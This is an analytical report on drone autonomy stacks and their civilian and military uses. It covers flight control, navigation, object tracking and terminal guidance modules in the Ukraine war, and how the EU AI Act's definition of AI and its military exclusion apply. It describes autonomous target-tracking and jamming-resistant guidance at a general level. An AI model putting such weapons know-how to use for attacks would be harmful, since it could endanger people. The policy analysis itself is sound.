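# Civilian drone autonomy and the military exclusion in AI regulation

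## The drone autonomy stack and the rules that may apply to it

A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. Companies and public bodies fly small drones to inspect power lines, survey land and search for missing people. Armed forces fly similar ones to watch and attack an enemy. A drone's autonomy stack is the layers of software and hardware that let it fly, navigate, see and act with little or no piloting. Much of the stack is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Software that keeps a camera pointed at a power-line insulator can also keep an attack drone aimed at a vehicle. Both uses are now routine, the military one especially in the war in Ukraine.

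The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, excludes military, defence and national security uses from its scope (the military exclusion). Civil aviation rules and export controls have different boundaries. A company that sells the same program to a power company and a defence ministry can therefore face different rules for the same code. Which rules apply depends on the buyer, the use and how the autonomy stack works, because the AI Act covers only some kinds of software.

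### The layers of the stack

Most designs divide the work between two computers. The flight controller, a small circuit board, keeps the aircraft in the air. A more powerful companion computer, usually running Linux, handles vision and planning. The two exchange messages over a cable. The table lists the layers from the motors upwards.

| Layer | Takes in | Puts out | Fixed logic or learned from data |
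|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller | Target position or pilot's commands; current position, speed and orientation | A command for each motor | Usually fixed; experimental learned versions exist |
| Position estimate | Motion sensors, compass, barometer, satellite signals, visual navigation | Position, speed and orientation | Usually fixed |
| Visual navigation | Camera images and motion sensors | Position and speed relative to the starting point | Fixed, learned or a mixture |
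| Obstacle avoidance | Depth measurements or a map; the planned path | A changed path, or a stop | Fixed, learned or both in parallel |
| Object detection | A camera image | Labelled boxes around objects, with confidence scores | Now mostly learned |
| Object tracker | Successive video frames and a box around one chosen object | The object's place in each new frame | Older ones mostly fixed, newer ones learned |
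| Mission planner | The task, a map, detected objects | Waypoints or actions | Usually fixed; some research systems use language models |
| Companion computer | Camera and other sensor data; the flight controller's status | Position data and flight commands for the flight controller | Hardware that runs either kind |

In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, a controller compares where the drone is with where it should be and computes a correction, such as a tilt and a thrust. A mixer then turns the correction into motor commands. Moore, Tokumaru and colleagues (2025) write the mixing step as τ = M†u in *ROSflight 2.0*, which describes an autopilot for researchers. Here u is the list of desired commands, τ is the list of outputs, and M† is the pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse) of M, a matrix that describes how the motors and control surfaces act on the airframe. Engineers work out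 M from the shape of the aircraft, so the mixing step involves no training.

But even this layer can be learned. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, replaced PX4's chain of controllers with a neural network trained in a simulator. According to PX4's *Neural Networks*, the network takes in 15 numbers (position error, orientation, and linear and angular velocity) and outputs four motor forces, and the module, which is still experimental, occupies about 50 kilobytes.

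The controller needs an estimate of the drone's position. PX4 computes this with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the drone's motion from its accelerometers and gyroscopes, then corrects the prediction with the other sensors, weighting each according to its uncertainty. By default, the filter accepts satellite data only if it comes from at least six satellites and has an estimated horizontal error under 3 metres. The filter's developers derived its equations by symbolic algebra, without training data.

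Satellite signals fail indoors, under bridges and wherever someone jams them. The usual substitute is visual navigation, in which software tracks how the camera image shifts from frame to frame, combines this with motion sensor data, and computes how far and in which direction the drone has moved since it started. PX4's *Visual Inertial Odometry (VIO)* explains that the companion computer sends the result to the Kalman filter, which accepts position data from any source that uses the right message format. A firm can therefore sell a vision module for a drone that someone else builds.

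Visual navigation does not require machine learning. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues, 2026) uses conventional optimisation to estimate position. Its software searches for the recent path that minimises the weighted sum of squared differences from laser scanner, radar, camera and motion sensor readings. Other teams train neural networks to estimate position. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (2026) covers learned estimates from motion sensors alone, which can serve as a short-term fallback when it is too dark or smoky for the camera.

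Obstacle avoidance can closely combine fixed and learned methods. Dharmadhikari and colleagues use three safeguards at once. A planner looks for a collision-free path on a map that the drone builds in flight. A navigation policy, which can be a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), steers directly from depth measurements. A final filter changes any command that violates a control barrier function, a mathematical condition on the commands that keeps the aircraft out of unsafe states. The team tested the reactive layer in a forest with the map-based planner switched off. In another trial, they put unmapped obstacles in the drone's path, and the reactive layer avoided them.

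*Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV on an Unmapped Transmission Tower* (Riss, Krátký and colleagues, 2026) describes a civilian system that shows the division clearly. A neural network, trained on roughly 3,200 photographs, draws boxes around insulators. The remaining steps in locating them use geometry. The software projects laser points onto the image, keeps those inside the box, groups them and fits a line. In a real flight, this method located insulators with a mean horizontal error of 0.16 metres. The mission planner is a state machine, a fixed list of stages with rules for moving between them. The drone circles the tower until it finds an insulator, flies to computed viewpoints, takes its pictures and resumes the circuit.

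Some research systems replace the planner with a large AI model. In *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025), the model chooses among a few actions, such as inspecting a spot or exploring a region, and an ordinary autonomy stack carries out the chosen action.

An object tracker has a narrower job than a detector. A person or another program marks one object, and the tracker finds it again in every following frame. Before deep learning, trackers mostly used correlation filters, which are fast but lose objects that change shape or pass behind something. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a trained network with a Kalman filter. In its example, the network locates the object 10 times a second and the filter runs 30 times a second, filling the gaps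 and predicting the object's position while it is hidden. A separate routine estimates the camera's own movement so that the filter does not treat a turn of the drone as movement of the object.

Neither the methods themselves nor their developers' affiliations mark these methods as civilian or military. Borne's team comes from a French-German defence research institute and two civilian universities. ROSflight 2.0 has one developer at AeroVironment, a maker of military drones, and the rest at Brigham Young University.

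### Which layers count as an AI system

The AI Act applies to a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude few of a drone's systems. Autonomy requires only some independence from human control. A system need not keep learning after deployment, so a neural network frozen before delivery can still qualify.

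The ability to infer distinguishes AI systems from other software. The Commission recognises two families of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. The definition excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, as well as basic data processing, classical heuristics, established methods of mathematical optimisation and very simple predictors such as averages.

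Under this test, a trained insulator detector is an AI system, because the Commission's examples include image classifiers trained on labelled pictures. An avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning and a neural flight controller should qualify for the same reason, but a mixer that multiplies commands by a fixed matrix should not.

The Kalman filter's status is less certain, because the guidelines mention neither drones nor Kalman filters. The filter estimates unknown quantities from noisy data, which sounds like inference. But people wrote its equations, engineers have used it since the 1960s, and the Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. The better reading is therefore that a filter alone falls outside the definition of an AI system. In *The Drone in the Room*, published by sUAS News, Richard Ryan, a barrister who specialises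 in drone law, says that flight controllers that execute fixed logic are "arguably" outside it too. He also warns engineers against arguing that a navigation system is "just maths", a description that fits every neural network equally well.

Path planners are even harder to classify. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based AI techniques, but it excludes from the definition a chess program that searches possible moves and scores them by a hand-written rule. A planner that generates possible paths and scores them resembles both. A simple state machine like the one in the insulator system is much more likely to fall outside the definition.

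A provider also has to decide whether to assess the layer, the module or the whole drone. The Commission wants the assessment to be based on the specific system's architecture and functions. Borne's tracker therefore seems to be an AI system despite its Kalman filter, because a trained network supplies the measurements. A drone sold with such a tracker would then contain an AI system even if every other layer runs fixed logic. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems carry no duties under the Act, so qualifying as one has limited consequences.

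### Three bodies of law

The main question under AI law is what a system is for. *Article 3* of the AI Act calls this the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses it under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, which are classed that way because of the product they belong to or how people use them. A system can be high-risk as a safety component, a part whose failure endangers people or property or which performs a safety function. In 2026 legislators added that a part performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or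 property (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). The buyer's industry does not settle whether the Act applies, and *When Commercial Drones Go to Work* (Aholainen and Hård af Segerstad, 2026) stresses that working in the defence sector does not by itself put a company outside it.

Civil aviation law deals with whether a drone is safe to fly. Its basis in the EU is Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, and the rules under it cover the aircraft, the people who operate it and the circumstances of the flight, such as height and distance from bystanders. Drones must comply whether they have no AI on board or a full autonomy stack. Aviation law and AI regulation overlap where AI affects the safety of an aircraft, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the aviation regulation in July 2026.

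Export control depends on who receives the item. Governments publish lists of goods, software and technology that nobody may export without a licence, and "dual-use" is a legal category with lists separate from those for military goods. Some entries set technical thresholds. Others cover parts "specially designed" for a controlled product or use, a term whose exact meaning differs between jurisdictions. An unlisted part can still need a licence under a catch-all control if the exporter knows, or the authorities give notice, that the buyer intends certain uses. Sending software abroad over the internet can count as an export, whether or not the software meets the AI Act's definition.

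### One quadcopter, four cases

As a hypothetical example, a manufacturer in the EU builds a quadcopter for inspecting power lines. It can stay in the air for 42 minutes and fly in gusts of up to 12 metres per second, and both figures matter for export control lists. Its flight controller runs fixed logic. A separate vision module has a camera and a companion computer. The module's software uses conventional geometry for visual navigation and a trained neural network for tracking objects. In its brochure, the manufacturer mentions only inspection.

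- Case A: the manufacturer sells the quadcopter to a European power company, which inspects its transmission towers with it.
- Case B: the manufacturer sells the same drone, with the same software, to a European defence ministry.
- Case C: the manufacturer sells the vision module alone to a drone maker in Ukraine, which will fit it to aircraft of its own design.
- Case D: the manufacturer builds a military version for a European army, and the army later lends it to a police force.

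## How civilian drone technology is used in the war in Ukraine

Sales like Case C, in which a Ukrainian drone maker buys a vision module from abroad, are routine in the war. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had only a handful of fixed-wing reconnaissance drones of its own and relied heavily on Chinese camera drones, according to KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics. Ukrainian firms now build millions of drones, and many layers of those drones still come from the civilian market. Engineers left some layers unchanged and reworked others until little of the civilian product remained. Anyone classifying an autonomy stack needs to be able to tell the unchanged layers from the reworked ones.

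### What Ukraine took from the civilian market

Ukrainian units fly the Mavic, a small off-the-shelf camera drone from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, at low altitude to watch the enemy and find targets for other weapons. Soldiers call it the "iPhone of drones" because it steadies itself and automates much of the flying, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Ukraine has no say in how DJI develops the aircraft. In March 2026, KSE Institute still described Mavics and drones from Autel, another Chinese maker, as widely used, although it regards them as a supply and security risk. Ukrainian firms have developed more than 35 reconnaissance models since the invasion, including several substitutes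 for the Mavic.

First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video from an onboard camera, came from drone racing. In 2022 Ukrainians improvised the first armed ones from commercial racing quadcopters. Makers later moved from 7-inch propellers to 9- and 10-inch ones because military units wanted heavier loads and longer range. The same basic aircraft can now attack, drop munitions, conduct surveillance or relay radio signals, depending on what it carries. Ukrainian companies made or assembled more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, and according to CSIS, domestic drones made up 96.2% of all the drones Ukraine's forces used that year. Domestically assembled drones can still contain imported parts. China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine, and KSE Institute still advises investors to reduce the industry's dependence on Asian microelectronics, motors and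 sensors.

The autopilot is often civilian software too. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that makes an add-on module for detecting targets, uses ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot comparable to PX4, for navigation and route planning. Vision software has similar origins. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that many developers start from free object detectors such as YOLOv8 and train small models that run on cheap chips. ZIR trained its model on openly available data. The model's categories include tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans.

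A team at Ukraine's defence ministry has labelled a large collection of drone footage and lets vetted companies train their models on selected parts of it inside a protected computing environment. A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and usual altitude. The resulting detector may have the same architecture as a civilian one, but only a military supplier could have obtained its training data.

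Firms then sell these functions as separate modules. Each module is a chip with software and sometimes a camera, and is usually smaller than a bar of soap. One module can work on many drones, though ZIR needs several weeks to a month to adapt its module to a new drone model. The vision module in Case C is one of these products.

### Why jamming created demand for onboard autonomy

An FPV drone normally depends on two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video. A jammer blocks them by transmitting on the same frequencies with more power. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and they use larger installations to disrupt wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones as well. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal, and a delay of two to three seconds makes a moving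 vehicle hard to hit. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. Highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%.

The link therefore tends to fail in the last moments of the flight, when the pilot needs it most. If software on the drone can take over before the drone enters the jammed area, a portable jammer near the target is much less effective.

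Jamming also deprives drones of satellite positioning, which created demand for visual navigation. The American drone maker Skydio had designed its X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, and the drone was poorly suited to this war because its fixed radio frequencies made it easy to jam. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites. CSIS notes that the X10D mainly meets the needs of commercial and public safety customers.

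Fibre-optic drones offered a simple alternative to onboard autonomy. They unspool a thin cable that carries commands and video and is immune to radio jamming. Both armies had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and began producing fibre-optic drones in large numbers. KSE Institute calls their rapid spread a defining trend of 2025. Their success suggests that units wanted a drone that could reach its target despite jamming and cared little whether it used AI.

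### What terminal guidance does

Terminal guidance is automatic steering towards a chosen target in the last part of a flight. Ukrainian makers also call it last-mile targeting or last-mile navigation. The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and selects it on the screen. An object tracker then follows the target from frame to frame, and other software turns the target's position in the image into flight commands. The drone continues towards the target even if the radio link fails, and some systems let the pilot make small corrections while the link holds. Several products also have a cruise mode for earlier in the flight, which keeps a drone that loses contact on course until it leaves the jammed area.

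Joanna Kakissis watched a test flight for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on to it. When the pilot let go of the control stick, the unarmed drone flew itself to the car.

The Kyiv Independent compares last-mile targeting to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. Simple versions lock on to a set of pixels and can lose the target when it passes through shadow or behind trees. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, uses a neural network to recognise the object itself despite such changes. The AI Act's definition of an AI system may therefore cover one module but not another with the same function.

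Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that a drone's software can tell a tank from a person, but that nobody has found a way for it to distinguish Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, or soldiers from civilians. The pilot has to make that judgement before locking the drone onto a target.

### What the makers' figures measure

The largest published order is for Skynode, a small computer that Auterion (2025), a software company based in Arlington and Munich, sells with its own software, a camera and a radio. In a July 2025 press release, the company announced a $50 million Pentagon contract to supply 33,000 Skynode kits to Ukraine and said that a drone with the kit can track and attack moving targets from up to a kilometre away. It also said it hoped for further orders from NATO countries. *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*, a Militarnyi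 article relaying a Financial Times interview, reports that chief executive Lorenz Meier promised delivery by the end of 2025. The contract and the promise do not establish how many kits arrived or how many flew.

InternetUA's *Компанії SkyFall та Auterion домовилися про спільне виробництво дронів у Німеччині* (2026) reports a newer figure from Meier, who said in November 2026 that Auterion and SkyFall, a Ukrainian drone maker, had delivered more than 50,000 drones with terminal guidance and target detection to Ukrainian units. This is again the supplier's own count. It covers complete drones from a partnership, so it cannot confirm that Auterion fulfilled the Pentagon contract.

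The Fourth Law's module, TFL-1, is much cheaper than Skynode. CSIS puts its price at $50 to $100 and the Kyiv Independent at roughly $70, while the Pentagon contract works out at about $1,500 per Skynode kit, if the whole sum paid for kits. The price of TFL-1 is easier to check than its performance. The company says the module adds 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone, and an FPV drone that included it sold for about $448 in September 2025. These figures imply a price of $41 to $75 for the module, which overlaps the published range.

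TFL-1 is usually described as taking control for the last 500 metres. That distance is the maker's specification, and it varies by product and date. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, which profiled The Fourth Law, gives 500 to 1,000 metres for the company's own drone. For a newer drone with the same module, the trade site DroneXL reports that the operator can select a target from up to 1,000 metres away. These figures don't measure how often the lock holds at those distances, or in what weather.

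The best-known claim is that TFL-1 raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the company that sells the module, gave this figure to the Kyiv Independent and described the results as preliminary. He raised money from venture investors in 2025. The newspaper's account does not give the number of flights, describe the targets or include a comparison group. If the brigade also gained experience or received better cameras or radios in the same period, the module would account for only part of the rise.

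The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time, so a rate of 80% would be about 1.6 to 2.7 times theirs, not four times. It also depends on which flights the brigade counted. Many FPV drones fail before the pilot sees a target, and the module cannot select a target itself, so a rate based only on flights that reached a lock would be much higher than one based on all launches.

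CSIS reports a similar jump, from 10–20% to 70–80%, for drones with autonomous navigation in general. Its figures rest on interviews with the armed forces and manufacturers, so they offer limited independent support. The Fourth Law's claims about overall mission success have also varied. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a two- to fourfold improvement, while DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* reports a two- to fivefold one. DroneXL calculated that a two- to fourfold improvement would make each successful strike roughly 40 to 70% cheaper, but warned that the inputs were the manufacturer's. The evidence supports the view that terminal guidance helps under jamming, but not a precise estimate of how much.

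### How far autonomy had spread by late 2026

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) casts doubt on the makers' claims. In June 2025 this American think tank concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and called the technology "raw". According to this manufacturer, terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but units struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target. The manufacturer also said that the drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. TFL-1 is a quadcopter module that takes over at that distance, and its maker says it can follow moving targets.

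CSIS found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". It noted that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of that year's drone production.

This disagreement is partly about definitions. CSIS defines autonomy as the ability to accomplish a goal with little or no supervision in an unpredictable environment. A drone that flies only its last 500 metres alone falls well short of that. The Institute for the Study of War does not count a drone with machine vision as fully AI-enabled, because a person still has to identify the target. The AI Act defines AI more broadly, and its definition probably covers a tracker with a trained network, so neither assessment is evidence that Ukrainian drones lacked AI in the legal sense.

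The makers' claim that guidance worked on small quadcopters was also disputed, but later events support it. The Fourth Law announced TFL-1 as a finished product in July 2025, a month after the Institute for the Study of War's assessment. By that autumn, the Kyiv Independent described last-mile targeting as fairly standard on FPV drones. In July 2026, The Fourth Law and TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest FPV producers, obtained certification for a drone with TFL-1 built in. Units can order the drone through state procurement or with points they earn for confirmed strikes.

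DroneXL cites a report that Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. That is probably a minority of production, since Ukraine made about 125,000 FPV drones a month in 2024 and KSE Institute estimates that the market for them more than doubled in value in 2025. In September 2025 Azhnyuk predicted that most frontline drones would have a similar system within six to nine months. Modules from other firms would raise the total, but the published figures do not show that the prediction came true.

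Production is also moving into the European Union. In September 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian firm Airlogix began producing more than 5,000 long-range strike drones at their factory in Germany, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026). Auterion and SkyFall plan a second joint venture there, according to Singsit's *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine* (2026). It would first make FPV attack drones for Ukraine and might later supply the German armed forces.

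Full autonomy has advanced more slowly. KSE Institute wrote in March 2026 that AI in the war was still mainly "human-in-the-loop", with a person involved in the decision. In September, McAuliffe (2026) judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them were plausible within a few years. Staff at The Fourth Law told NPR in October that people select the targets for its drones. Some other drones have selected their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in which ten drones did so, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian drone that chose its own target killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

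Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country needs to take drone operators off the battlefield, and The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is the ultimate objective. For now, the product a European supplier is most likely to encounter is a module that steers a drone towards a target picked by a person.

### How dual-use firms organise their products

Skydio develops its civilian and military products from the same technical base. In 2014 it introduced object tracking so that consumer drones could film athletes, and it later adapted the software for military reconnaissance. Its engineers still refine the detection models, which now also work on thermal images. They also raised the ceiling for the drone's visual navigation from 30 metres to 300, using both conventional geometric methods and the company's own flight data. Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones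 to Ukraine, where units use them mainly to find and track targets. Because the products share a technical base, an improvement made for one group of customers can easily reach the other, and the company may find it hard to say which parts of the code are military.

More than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones made by Quantum Systems, a company based in Germany, the United States and Australia, are in use in Ukraine. Customers can change the nose and cameras for each mission, and a commercial Nvidia computer processes the images on board. When CSIS wrote its study, the company was developing target recognition as a separate software package, Receptor AI, and planned to train it on Ukrainian data. Someone classifying a Vector could in principle assess the aircraft with and without that package.

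Azhnyuk took a third route and founded new companies. An earlier business, Petcube, has sold about a million cameras that let owners watch their pets and throw them treats. In 2023 Azhnyuk set up The Fourth Law for autonomy and Odd Systems for thermal cameras. The founder brought experience from pet cameras to weapons, but none of the published accounts describes a transfer of code. The Fourth Law's autonomy software may later move into civilian products, since the company sees uses for it in logistics, construction and agriculture.

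Auterion supplies an operating system, AuterionOS, that other companies build into their drones. Every aircraft from its planned venture with SkyFall would combine SkyFall's airframe with Auterion's electronics and operating system. Auterion now calls itself a defence software company, and *Auterion Wins $50M Pentagon Contract to Deliver 33,000 AI‑Driven Drone Strike Kits* (McNabb, 2025) presents the Pentagon order as part of its "evolution into a defense software player". A firm's brochure from a few years ago may therefore poorly describe what its software is for today.

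Ukrainian defence technology companies raised about $129 million in 2025, and the largest sums went to AI and software. According to KSE Institute, investors see AI and software as less risky than hardware or weapons and less constrained by export restrictions. Whether they are right about the restrictions depends on what the program does.

### Which layers changed

The table sorts the main layers by how much they differ from their civilian originals. It relies on descriptions by users, makers and analysts, who did not compare source code, so "reused" means only that they mention no significant changes.

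| Layer or product | Example in Ukraine | Change from the civilian version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete camera drone | DJI Mavic | Reused |
| Autopilot | ArduPilot in ZIR's system | Reused, with a military module attached |
| Onboard computer | Nvidia computer in the Vector | Reused |
| Airframe | FPV drones | Modified: larger propellers and heavier loads |
| Visual navigation | Skydio X10D | Modified: works at greater heights |
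| Object tracker | Skydio's athlete tracking | Modified: follows military targets |
| Object detection | Models based on free detectors | Modified: trained on military equipment |
| Terminal guidance | TFL-1 | Built for war from general vision techniques |
| Automatic bomb release | TFL-2, also from The Fourth Law | Built for war |

Navigation is the hardest layer to classify as civilian or military, because the same program can serve a bridge inspector and, without any change, a reconnaissance unit under jamming. Shield AI, an American defence company, estimates a drone's position with factor graph optimisation, the same kind of calculation that Dharmadhikari and colleagues use in their research software.

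Detection is easier to classify as civilian or military, provided the assessment looks beyond the source code. A general-purpose detector runs the same program whether engineers train it on insulators or on tanks, and only the training images and the resulting weights differ. The list of object categories that a detector recognises helps, but some categories are ambiguous. Trucks and minivans appear in ZIR's model and could equally appear in a traffic survey, whereas air defence systems have no obvious place in a civilian product.

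A link between the tracker and the flight controls is weak evidence of terminal guidance, because a drone that films a cyclist also steers by its tracker. Closing in on the tracked object is stronger evidence, because a filming drone keeps its distance.

The manufacturer in Case C trained its tracker for power-line inspection, so the module is an unmodified civilian layer when sold. If the Ukrainian buyer then retrains the tracker on combat footage and writes the steering software for an attack, the buyer has made the military modification. But if the manufacturer does this work before delivery at the buyer's request, it is selling something close to TFL-1, even if the camera, the computer and most of the code are the same as in the inspection drone.

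## Deciding whether the AI Act's military exclusion applies

Once a company knows that its drone contains an AI system, it has to work out whether the AI Act covers that system. The military exclusion is in Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full on its web page *Article 2 Scope*. The paragraph contains three rules. The first keeps the Act from affecting areas outside EU law or the member states' powers over national security. The second, which matters most to a drone company, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third excludes systems that have not been marketed or put into service in the Union, but whose output is used there exclusively for the same purposes.

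The European Union amended other paragraphs of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change the military exclusion. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows the original wording. The most detailed official reading of the exclusion is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They mainly cover the uses of AI that the Act bans, but section 2.5.1 explains the military exclusion for the whole Act. Like the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, they do not bind the courts.

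A company should first check whether anyone markets, puts into service or uses the system in the Union. If so, it should list the system's purposes and check whether all of them are military, defence or national security purposes.

### Why the legislators excluded military uses

The legislators explained the exclusion in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the numbered statements of reasons that precede the regulation's articles. Their main reason is that, under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence uses, they add that public international law governs defence policy and is therefore the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, they cite the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already apply to it.

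A system outside the AI Act is still subject to other laws. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, lists the law of armed conflict, export control, procurement law and, where the system processes personal data, data protection law. CMS also says AI systems that affect targeting should undergo a legal review before deployment and again when their functions change materially. The European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research, does not pay for systems that select and strike people without meaningful human control.

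Some of these laws have their own military exclusions, with different tests. Aholainen and Hård af Segerstad note that the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with software, exempts products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence. An unmodified inspection drone is therefore not exempt, even if an army buys it. They also warn that a commercial drone operator is not exempt from data protection law merely because its client works in defence.

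### Is the system on the Union market or in use there?

Article 2(1) connects a system to the EU in three main ways:

- A provider places the system on the Union market or puts it into service in the Union. The provider's own location is irrelevant.
- A deployer has its place of establishment, or is located, in the Union.
- A provider or deployer is in another country, but someone uses the system's output in the Union.

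The Act also covers importers and distributors, as well as manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product under their own name. A drone maker that buys a vision module and sells the finished aircraft under its own brand is one of these manufacturers.

Placing a system on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of business, for distribution or use on the Union market. According to the European Commission, neither the price nor the method of supply matters, so a free download, cloud access and a chip inside a drone can all qualify. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use in the Union, or starting to use one's own system there, for its intended purpose. A company that writes a tracker for its own inspection crews therefore puts an AI system into service without selling anything.

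The Act does not cover research, development or testing before that point, such as training a tracker in a simulator. This exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, which probably include a trial flight along a live power line.

### Case C: a sale to Ukraine

Article 2(1) can settle Case C regardless of the module's purpose. The manufacturer sends its vision module to a drone maker in Ukraine, which is outside the EU. It supplies nothing for distribution or use on the Union market, and nobody puts the module into service in the Union. The manufacturer's EU address does not change this, because whether the Act covers a provider depends on where the system goes. On this reading, the AI Act does not apply to the sale, and the answer would be the same if the buyer wanted the module for crop spraying. The manufacturer does not need the military exclusion, although export control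 still applies.

If the manufacturer delivers its module to a factory in Germany like the one that Auterion and Airlogix run, it is probably supplying the Union market, even if every finished drone goes to Ukraine. To qualify for the exclusion, it would then have to show that the module's purposes are exclusively military.

Output can also come back into the Union, for example if a Ukrainian unit passes the tracker's detections to an EU country. By its wording, the rule on output covers providers and deployers outside the EU, so it would apply to the Ukrainian drone maker and the unit, not to the European manufacturer of the module. If only an army's intelligence staff use the detections, the exclusion in Article 2(3) applies. If a border police force uses them, that exclusion does not apply, though Article 2(4) has a separate one for foreign public authorities that cooperate with EU police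 under agreements with adequate safeguards. Recital 22 limits the rule to output intended for use in the Union, so a video that reaches a European analyst by accident should not trigger it.

An EU company that operates drones in Ukraine is in a different position from one that only sells them. If it surveys minefields so that farmers can return to their land, the Act applies to it on the wording of Article 2, because it is a deployer established in the Union and its purpose is humanitarian.

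### Which purposes the exclusion covers

According to the European Commission, the exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on what a system is for, regardless of who operates it. In its example, a national intelligence agency asks a private operator to use live biometric identification to gather intelligence, and the operator's use falls outside the Act. The same should apply when a drone firm flies reconnaissance for an army under contract.

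The Act can apply even to a defence ministry. If the ministry sends its drones to look for survivors in a flooded town, the purpose is humanitarian, and the Commission lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a military system within the Act. The Act also covers the EU's own security agencies, such as the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex.

The military exclusion doesn't cover law enforcement, which causes more confusion because police forces and armies often buy similar drones. The Act defines law enforcement as work by or for law enforcement authorities to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime or to carry out criminal penalties, including protection against threats to public security. The Act therefore applies to a tracker that follows a suspect's car for the police, even if the army's use of the same tracker is excluded.

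National security is harder to separate from public security. The Commission uses the Court of Justice's 2020 definition from *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about French and Belgian laws that made telecom companies store data on their customers' communications and locations. The Court defined national security as the overriding interest in protecting the state's essential functions and society's most basic interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially direct threats to the state or its population, such as terrorism. In other cases, the Court has held that road safety and the administration of justice are not matters of national security.

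The Court also distinguished national security from public security. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's summary of the case, *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment* (2020), records that threats to national security differ by their nature and particular seriousness from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security. Governments could order blanket data storage only against a serious threat that was "genuine and present or foreseeable", for a limited time and subject to independent review.

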